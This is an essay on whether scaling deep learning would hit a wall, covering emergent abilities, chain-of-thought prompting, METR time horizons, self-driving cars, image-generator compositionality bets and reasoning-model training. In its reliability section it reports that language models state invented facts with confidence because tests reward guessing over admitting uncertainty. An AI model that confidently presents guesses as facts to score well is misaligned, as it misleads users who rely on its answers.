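BIG-bench also showed that improvement could be abrupt. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size. Jason Wei and colleagues collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, while the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

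If this is right, a list of failures is weak evidence about what the next model will be able to do. But this view gives equally little support to scaling, since nobody can tell whether the next jump will come.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose that an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are correct. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of a point is

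P = p^5

Consider a model that has the same independent chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right. As that chance rises from 50 to 70 and then 90 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3 to 17 and then 59 percent. With partial credit for each correct digit, the same progress looks smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench occurred under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

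Their argument explains many of the graphs, but a sum with four correct digits out of five is still useless to someone who needs the answer. Forecasting also remains hard, because a smooth curve for individual digits helps only if forecasters think to measure it beforehand and know how high p must be for the whole task. The formula also suggests that reasoning improved late because many steps in a long argument have to be right at once.

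Larger models did worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In June 2022 a group of researchers announced a prize for finding such tasks. They received 99 entries and gave third prizes to 11, but found none that deserved a higher award. One winning task asked models to end a quotation with a given word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and finish the saying with "fonder".

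Here the model followed instructions less well because it had memorized text better, which is the kind of fault Marcus meant. But when Wei and colleagues tried the 11 tasks on the largest version of PaLM, trained with five times as much computation as any model in the contest, only four still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell at first and then recovered as the models grew, so extrapolating a decline was no safer than extrapolating an improvement.

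### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that GPT-3 reasoned much better when the prompt ended with the words "Let's think step by step". Its score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on a harder set. Wei and colleagues had shown in January that worked examples had a similar effect, mainly in very large models. Writing out the steps lets the model build on each one instead of giving the final answer immediately.

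This was awkward for Marcus's argument, because the same model with the same weights had reasoned badly in one set of tests and fairly well in another. Marcus was suspicious and asked Davis to look into it. Davis made the method fail on his first try, by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that the cow would be alive again in nine months, reasoning that burying the cow takes a few hours and that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

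*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) reports several variations. Davis asked when the cow would be alive again "in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk", and GPT-3's answer referred to Judgment Day. When he asked whether she would ever be alive again, it answered no. The word "when" implies that the cow will return, and GPT-3 usually answered as if that were true. It could answer correctly that she would not return, but it did not use that fact to reject the question. In another case, its answer stated that a dead cow gives no milk, then gave 49 gallons a week as a second solution.

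Davis described his selection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", so it shows that the steps could look like reasoning without reaching a sensible conclusion, but not how often the method went wrong. Kojima and colleagues' scores came from hundreds of problems and are better evidence of the method's average effect. In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave models worked examples for 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average person. With written steps, an OpenAI model trained on computer code beat the average person on 17 of them. Developers later trained reasoning models to work this way.

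### Reliability by late 2026

Language models still sometimes state invented facts with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. On an OpenAI test of questions about people, the reasoning model o1 gave false answers 16 percent of the time, while its successor o3, released in April 2025, did so 33 percent of the time.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, explained the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. OpenAI reported that on a test of obscure facts, an older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly but only 26 percent incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest.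 Hallucination therefore depends on what developers reward as well as on size.

A second weakness appeared when researchers altered familiar questions. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, they added that five of the kiwis were rather small, and many models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered some models' scores by as much as 65 percent, and an early reasoning model's by 17.5 percent. This supports the suspicion that high scores partly reflected familiar wording. Models have since done well on unpublished material, such as new Olympiad problems and the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so memorised wording cannot be the main explanation of their success today.

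METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR estimates that the horizon was about nine seconds for GPT-3 and four minutes for GPT-4. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress was still fast but was becoming harder to measure.

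That rise is remarkable, but a time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. METR also publishes horizons for 80 percent success, which are much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, the 50 percent horizon was 14.5 hours and the 80 percent horizon was about one hour. If the model made random errors at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or nearly five hours. The larger gap suggests that the model failed a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones. Marcus complained about the same unevenness in much less capable models.

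The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

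It is also unclear how far the measure applies outside its own tasks. METR tried models on some tasks that need judgement, as Newsroom America also reported. Its staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

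Epoch AI, a research group, gave its own everyday work to six models, including two of the most capable, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. By late 2026, models had long since stopped making the specific glaring mistakes of 2020 and could do much expert work, but users still could not safely assume that any given piece of that work was correct.

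### Radiology and driving

Marcus thought reliability mattered most where mistakes are dangerous. One of the two examples in his Nautilus essay was radiology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Marcus observed in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist.

Hinton was wrong about the date and about the need for new radiologists. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), gives him some support. It compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women. In one, two radiologists read each image,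 while in the other, a program rated the risk first and in most cases only one radiologist then read the image.

Screening with the program detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common, but this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that the program cut reading work by 44 percent. The program helped radiologists do one well-defined task better and with less effort, but a radiologist still read every image. The trial supports neither Hinton's original advice nor the view that deep learning is too unreliable for medicine.

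Marcus's second example was a Tesla that encountered a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and its driver had to take over. Marcus argued that driving involves many such outliers and that networks handle them badly.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its own analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same article reported that several cars drove into a closed freeway construction zone that autumn, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then paused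 driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company said that nobody had been hurt.

A row of police cars across a freeway is an outlier much like a person standing in the road with a stop sign, and almost any human driver would have understood it. Marcus was right that such failures would persist. But a self-driving car that makes strange mistakes can still cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, who fall asleep or look at their phones. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the effect of scale, because its cars combine neural networks with laser sensors, detailed maps and much engineering specific to driving.

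## Whether image generators can follow a complex description

Image generators allowed a narrower test of whether errors would disappear, and anyone could check the result by comparing the picture with its description. In 2022 Scott Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table under everything. The pictures had most of the right shapes and colours, but in the wrong combinations.

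Following a complex description depends on compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are arranged. "A red sphere on a blue cube" and "a blue sphere on a red cube" contain the same words, and only their order determines which object is red. Marcus identified this problem as the wall in April 2022, soon after DALL-E 2 appeared. Later that year, Marcus (2022) wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that compositionality was what he had meant by a wall "more than anything else".

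Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised the same objection to the neural networks of the 1980s, and Marcus repeated it in a 2001 book. A program that manipulates symbols can apply "X on Y" to any X and any Y. A network that has only learned which things usually appear together should draw ordinary scenes well and fail on odd ones. This prediction could be tested, and it gave a more definite meaning to the "wall" in the title of Marcus's March essay.

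### Captions as bags of words

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match captions with images. One network turns a caption into a list of numbers, and the other turns an image into a list of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images made the two lists similar when the caption belonged to the image. DALL-E 2 used CLIP's numbers to guide what it drew.

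Matching captions with images seldom requires word order. Suppose a training batch contains pictures of a red box on a blue box, a beach, and a plate of pasta. The words "red", "blue" and "box", in any order, are enough to identify the first picture. Order would matter only if the batch also contained a picture of a blue box on a red box, and Gwern pointed out in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* that such pairs are rare. CLIP could therefore treat a caption as an unordered "bag of words" and still do well in training.

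OpenAI's *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reported that DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator, at giving two cubes two different colours. When the researchers reconstructed pictures from CLIP's numerical encodings, the colours often moved from one object to another.

Later experiments supported this explanation but complicated it. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that CLIP did no better than chance at telling which colour belonged to which shape, while the generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion sometimes succeeded. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text network, so the network cannot discard word order completely. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the fault to how CLIP links text and images, not to how it represents either one separately.

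Gwern thought that a better text network would solve much of the problem. The one in the basic version of CLIP had only about 60 million parameters and had learned from short captions. Google's Imagen used a much larger language model trained on ordinary text. Imagen did worse on prompts about colours and positions when researchers replaced that model with CLIP's text network.

Imagen still had trouble with unusual scenes. It could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when prompted for a horse riding an astronaut, it drew the astronaut on top again. Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, then got the right picture by rewording the prompt. Marcus argued in *Horse rides astronaut* that since Imagen could draw the scene, it must have failed to connect the original sentence with the picture.

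### The tests of 2022

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tried 14 captions and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten correct images. One caption described Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups. Nobody in the images did chin-ups, and Washington did not seem to be there. When they specified a couple caught in heavy rain with no umbrellas, half the oil paintings included an umbrella.

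In other ways, DALL-E 2 did better than Marcus and colleagues expected. It could show a scene from above, and it drew a maple tree in January without leaves. They had chosen captions to expose weaknesses. They noted that one good picture in ten might satisfy an artist, but that this success rate would be far too low for a system on which people's safety depended.

Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2 more systematically in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They chose 15 relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", and made five short prompts for each by randomly picking from 12 objects and characters. DALL-E 2 generated 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people selected the images that matched the prompt. On average, they selected only 22 percent.

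Success depended heavily on the scene. Acceptance averaged 87 percent for a child touching a bowl but 11 percent for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman inferred that it had seen many spoons in cups and had not learned what "in" and "on" mean. They could not check this against the training data, but the pattern is what Marcus's account predicts. *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) reported that the model was similarly unreliable with eight features of grammar, including passives, word order and negation.

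Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested CLIP and other networks that match text with images, not the generators themselves. Each of their 400 examples has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The network gives every combination of caption C and image I a score, s. To pass the strictest measure, it must score both correct combinations above both incorrect ones:

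min[s(C₀, I₀), s(C₁, I₁)] > max[s(C₀, I₁), s(C₁, I₀)]

A network that scored at random would pass one example in six, because only one of the six ways to choose the top two of four image-caption combinations is right. A network that ignored word order could never pass, since it would give both captions the same score for any image. People passed 85.5 percent of the examples, CLIP passed 8 percent, and the best network passed 14.5 percent, which is below chance. A network can fall below chance by giving the same image the higher score with both captions.

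Some examples were difficult for reasons other than word order. An analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) found that 19.5 percent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual wording. Most of the examples had neither problem, so these problems cannot explain the whole gap between the networks and people.

### Alexander's bet with Vitor

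Alexander's guess that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems drew an objection from a reader called Vitor. Vitor thought that the failures came from the lack of an internal world model, and that truly fixing them would be about as hard as creating general intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it and named Gwern as the judge of any disagreement. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator they could get access to would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

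- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral

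Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. Robots could replace the people, because some generators refused to draw humans.

These terms were generous. A generator with a 10 percent chance of getting each picture right would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success on each prompt, and about a 77 percent chance of winning the bet.

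Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, judged two of the rounds:

| Date | Generator | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

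The second round was disputed. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander accepted Imagen's cat, llama and basketball pictures and declared that he had won. Surge AI showed the pictures to ten people. Nine approved the best cat picture, but the group split evenly over the llama because its bell looked like a globe, and nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. When Surge AI asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned lipstick or a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

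Marcus objected that Alexander had used too few prompts, allowed too many attempts and picked the best result from several generators. He compared the outcome to a few coin tosses. The comparison is too harsh for a whole scene, which a generator would hardly ever get right by chance, but it fits the problem of matching features to objects. If a generator puts a hat on either a robot or a cat at random, at least one of ten pictures will almost certainly show the cat in the hat.

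The number of correct pictures is therefore more informative than a pass. In the January 2024 round, Surge AI judged nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures correct, which is hard to attribute to luck. It judged only two of the farmer pictures correct, mainly because most of the basketballs looked orange, and none of the other 30. It also judged none of the 50 pictures from Midjourney, a rival generator, correct.

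Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o then got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Looking back, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier generators, which had got some of the prompts right "by coincidence".

### Known prompts and new ones

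Alexander opened his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus conceded the bet, but argued in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that five prompts could not show mastery. The prompts had also been public for three years, so developers might have trained on similar ones.

He gave GPT-4o a new scene with five characters in a row on a stage. A doctor held a bicycle that had lost its wheels, and a child held a donkey. Beside them were a bear with three heads, a five-legged dog and a one-armed person. The model failed four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

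GPT-4o's errors on Marcus's new scene are good evidence that it had not mastered complex descriptions, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the bet's prompts, because the new scene was also much harder. The errors Marcus listed were in the parts of single figures, whereas DALL-E 2 had often given one character's features to another. He also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew another scene that was not in the bet, a nightclub where a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it.

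Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o did not get entirely right. It described a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. He expected the problem to go away when AI could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue.

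Marcus predicted that failures like those he had found would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he attributed this to limits inherent in language models. With a year to go, tests of newer generators support his prediction, but not necessarily his explanation.

### The generators of 2026

The older tests have become too easy. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores on GenEval, a 2023 test of objects, colours, numbers and positions, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Its successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts of increasing complexity (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026).

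Hu and colleagues wrote 801 much harder prompts with the help of AI. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice whose numbers add up to 131. To check the dice, an AI model draws a box around each one and reads its number, then an ordinary program counts the dice and adds up the numbers. The strict score, shown here for five systems, is the percentage of prompts for which the image meets every condition.

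| System | All prompts | Space and perspective | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 26.7 | 58.4 |

GPT-4o's image generator passed all five of Alexander's prompts, but GPT-Image-1, the version OpenAI sells to software developers, fails about 95 percent of the prompts that Hu and colleagues chose for their difficulty. Many of those prompts require arithmetic or factual knowledge as well as compositionality.

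The rewritten prompts help to separate these abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, could work out beforehand what the dice should show, and the score for hidden calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The score for space and perspective did not improve, so a generator that is told exactly what belongs in a picture may still misplace things.

GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program to draw each picture. Its pictures were less attractive, but code can give every object an exact position. This result supports Marcus's view that explicit structure helps, although a neural network wrote the code.

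### What changed besides size

Alexander had predicted on Astral Codex Ten that DALL-E 3 would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and would solve all of these problems. It solved only some of them, and OpenAI had changed more than the model's size.

One change was to the training captions. Captions on the web often leave out where things are, and a generator cannot learn to connect words with details that no caption mentions. OpenAI therefore trained DALL-E 3 on detailed captions written by another AI model. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this markedly improved how well DALL-E 3 followed prompts. Developers also began using language models to expand a user's request before the generator draws the image.

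Many newer generators have replaced CLIP's text network with a language model. Those that still use CLIP's network can attach features to the wrong objects. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method. Gwern adds that Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 seem to produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text, so each piece can depend on the ones before it. The first DALL-E also worked this way.

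Size alone explains little of the difference between some generators. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) lists scores for the part of GenEval that tests position. Sana, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.21, and FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion, scored 0.20. Qwen-Image, with 27 billion, scored 0.76. Sana used a language model to process its prompts, so using one was not enough by itself for a high score either.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the captions and keeping the network, images and computing power the same. Longer descriptions in ordinary prose hardly reduced the training error, while captions with separate fields for objects, positions and relations reduced it steadily. The pictures also improved when a larger language model filled in these fields from a user's request. Scale therefore helped, but partly by improving the language model that prepared the description.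 This fits Alexander's original guess about a better language model more closely than his forecast about enlarging the same design.

In 2022, Marcus saw no good reason to expect Imagen to avoid DALL-E 2's problems, because both treated a sentence as a string of words rather than a tree showing its grammatical structure. He underestimated how much generators could improve without such trees. But the separate fields that Chen and colleagues used make some of that structure explicit, and *CCG Diffusion* (2026) goes further by using a grammar parser to guide an image generator.

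## Whether later progress came from scale alone

Image generators improved partly because they got larger and partly because their methods changed. Language models also changed in several ways besides size after 2022, so their progress alone does not show that scaling was enough. Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus stated the disagreement most precisely in June 2022, when both gave probabilities.

### Five forecasts

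Alexander made these forecasts:

1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, and Marcus will admit it (97 percent).
2. Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old (66 percent).
3. The first system that most people accept as AGI will be a descendant, in some important way, of the deep learning that produced GPT-3 (90 percent).
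4. It will also not involve a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding symbolic systems of the kind Marcus recommends (66 percent).
5. It will involve no further paradigm shift at all, apart from necessities such as sensors and room for longer inputs (40 percent).

Marcus largely agreed with the first and found the next two too vague. He accepted the last two as bets, putting the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation "as part of the mix" at 80 percent. Neither bet can be settled until most people agree that AGI exists.

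The last two forecasts each include the one before, so subtraction gives Alexander's probabilities for four separate outcomes:

| How AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| From deep learning, with no further paradigm shift | 40% |
| From deep learning, with a shift other than added symbols | 26% |
| From deep learning, with a shift to deliberately added symbols | 24% |
| Not from deep learning | 10% |

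Marcus compared his 80 percent with a figure of 34 percent for Alexander, which he seems to have reached by subtracting 66 from 100. But that 34 percent includes the 10 percent chance that AGI would not descend from deep learning. Alexander's probability is therefore between 24 percent, if people deliberately added symbols to none of those systems, and 34 percent, if they added them to all. Marcus also compared his 90 percent for a paradigm shift with 60 percent for Alexander. The 60 percent is right, since an AGI built without deep learning would surely count as a shift.

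The two men's figures for symbols are also for slightly different claims. If a network learned to write and run its own programs, both could say they had been right, because AGI would include symbol manipulation, as Marcus expected, but might not involve deliberately adding it, which Alexander thought unlikely to be needed.

### What would count as a paradigm shift

Marcus noticed a similar problem with the word "descendant". He imagined an AGI that was half language model and half CYC, a database of common-sense facts and rules that people had been writing by hand since the 1980s. Its makers could say it descended from GPT-3, and he could claim a moral victory for hybrids.

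Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, had asked people in the field for predictions that could turn out to be false. When Marcus asked him to define his terms, he described the current regime in a short tweet. Marcus then proposed to count anything outside that description as a paradigm shift, such as a system in which the language model was only one component, alongside a memory for storing and retrieving statements. He would feel especially vindicated if the shift connected to traditional symbolic tools. He pointed to MRKL, a design from the company AI21 that passes some questions to programs such as calculators.

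A definition of this kind works only if it covers everything that might change. Marcus ended by asking whether scaling and three existing network designs could produce AGI: transformers, the convolutional networks used for images, and the recurrent networks used for text before transformers. His list leaves out how developers train a network and what software they connect it to, and many of the most important changes after 2022 were in those two areas.

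Even when a design changed, it was hard to say whether the change was a paradigm shift. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford University, thought such a shift was almost certainly necessary because GPT-3 had no external memory. One of Marcus's readers then asked about *Memorizing Transformers*, a paper from that March that had already added such a memory to a transformer. If adding external memory was the necessary shift, it had happened before the debate about it began.

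Alexander would not count a change as a paradigm shift if it left AGI not much more different from the AI of 2022 than the AI of 2022 was from the AI of 2015. But the transformer dates from 2017, so this standard seems to allow a change about as large as the one that made GPT-3 possible. The forecast could therefore come true after a change that many researchers would call a paradigm shift, even though it sounds like a claim that existing designs were enough.

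### Cicero

A disputed case came within six months. On 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and winning without allies is very hard. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its human opponents' average of 12.4 percent.

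Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3, and was trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. A separate planning program used the board and the conversation to predict each player's likely moves, then searched for moves that would do well against those predictions without straying far from how people play. The language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and other programs removed messages that were nonsensical or unwise.

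Marcus and Ernest Davis welcomed Cicero as evidence for structured, partly symbolic systems, and its success certainly did not show that size is enough. But it could play only Diplomacy, and much of its structure would have been useless for anything else. Richard Sutton's followers could also count its planning as search, one of the general methods he favours.

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, later joined OpenAI and helped build o1, the company's first reasoning model. Like Cicero, o1 deliberates before it acts, but it does so in written text, without a separate planning program.

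### Human feedback and tools

By 2022 OpenAI had already begun to change how it trained language models. In March of that year, Long Ouyang and colleagues described a method with three steps. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers, and a second network learned to give each answer a score, r, that would predict their choices:

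P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula gives an 88 percent chance that a person will prefer A. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Fine-tuning with human feedback is a newer training method rather than a form of scaling or symbol manipulation. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They judged how well the answers followed instructions, so the result does not show that the smaller model knew more or reasoned better.

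The method also helped with a task that Marcus had cited as evidence against scaling. In the autumn of 2022 he discussed a test by Laura Ruis and colleagues, in which a model has to understand that "I wore gloves" means "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6 percent, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus suggested that a ceiling of about 80 percent on even one such task might be "game over for scaling". In a later version of the study, GPT-4 scored about 86 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, about as well as people do. So 80 percent was not a ceiling, but much of the gain came from training models to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that size alone is enough either.

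In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to a web browser and to an interpreter, a program that runs code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a short program that multiplies two numbers. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The interpreter manipulates symbols in Marcus's strict sense, and people deliberately connected it to the model. The network learns from examples and practice when to use the tool and what request to write.

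### Reasoning models

OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024. According to Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, such models work through hard problems on an internal scratchpad, after training that rewards concrete results such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek explained a similar method in January 2025.

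DeepSeek's model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training procedure then compares each reward, r, with the others for the same problem:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

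In its purest test of the method, DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to predict text. The training raised the model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without adding any parameters. This is strong evidence that a change in training could produce gains that nobody had achieved by enlarging a text predictor. It doesn't show that size was unimportant, because the model already had 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek found that the same training worked much less well on a smaller model.

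The model contains no hand-written rules of reasoning. A program that follows explicit rules checks the model's answers, but only during training. The network therefore gets some of the benefit of exact rules without having them built in, as Yann LeCun and Nando de Freitas would have hoped.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as training went on. A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain of steps gives it more computation for a hard problem. Brown had seen the benefit of this in poker, where he said that letting a program spend 20 seconds on a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger would have.

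Longer computation is scaling in a sense, but few people in 2022 had that kind in mind. The scaling laws of that time concerned the computing power used for training. An optimist can reply that the general idea was always to use more computation. Sutton's essay supports that reading, since he recommends search as well as learning. That reply is a weaker defence of anyone who expected GPT-3 to reach general intelligence simply by being made larger.

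Marcus had promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could understand whole novels and films. Nobody has built a model that is just a much larger GPT-3, presumably because developers found cheaper ways to improve. The purest form of the scaling hypothesis therefore remains untested, and neither side can claim that its prediction came true.

### Diminishing returns

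In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were no longer improving as fast as their developers had hoped. Sam Altman replied on X, "there is no wall". Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been an age of scaling and that AI was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". In his interview with Leah Hoffmann, Marcus saw his 2022 essay as confirmed and said the companies' big training runs were not giving the results they expected.

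In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Its scores help separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning training. The table shows the percentage of questions that it and two other models answered correctly. GPT-4o was an earlier, much cheaper model, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
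| Graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Obscure facts | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so size still helped. Reasoning training improved mathematics results far more, even in a small model, but size was a great advantage for recalling obscure facts, which a model cannot work out by thinking longer. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and it ended developers' access to GPT-4.5 within five months.

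Part of the dispute was over what "diminishing returns" meant. The scaling laws imply that each further improvement costs more than the last, so returns on money were bound to diminish. Evidence that scaling had hit a wall would have to show models performing worse than those laws predict, and news reports of disappointed companies do not show that.

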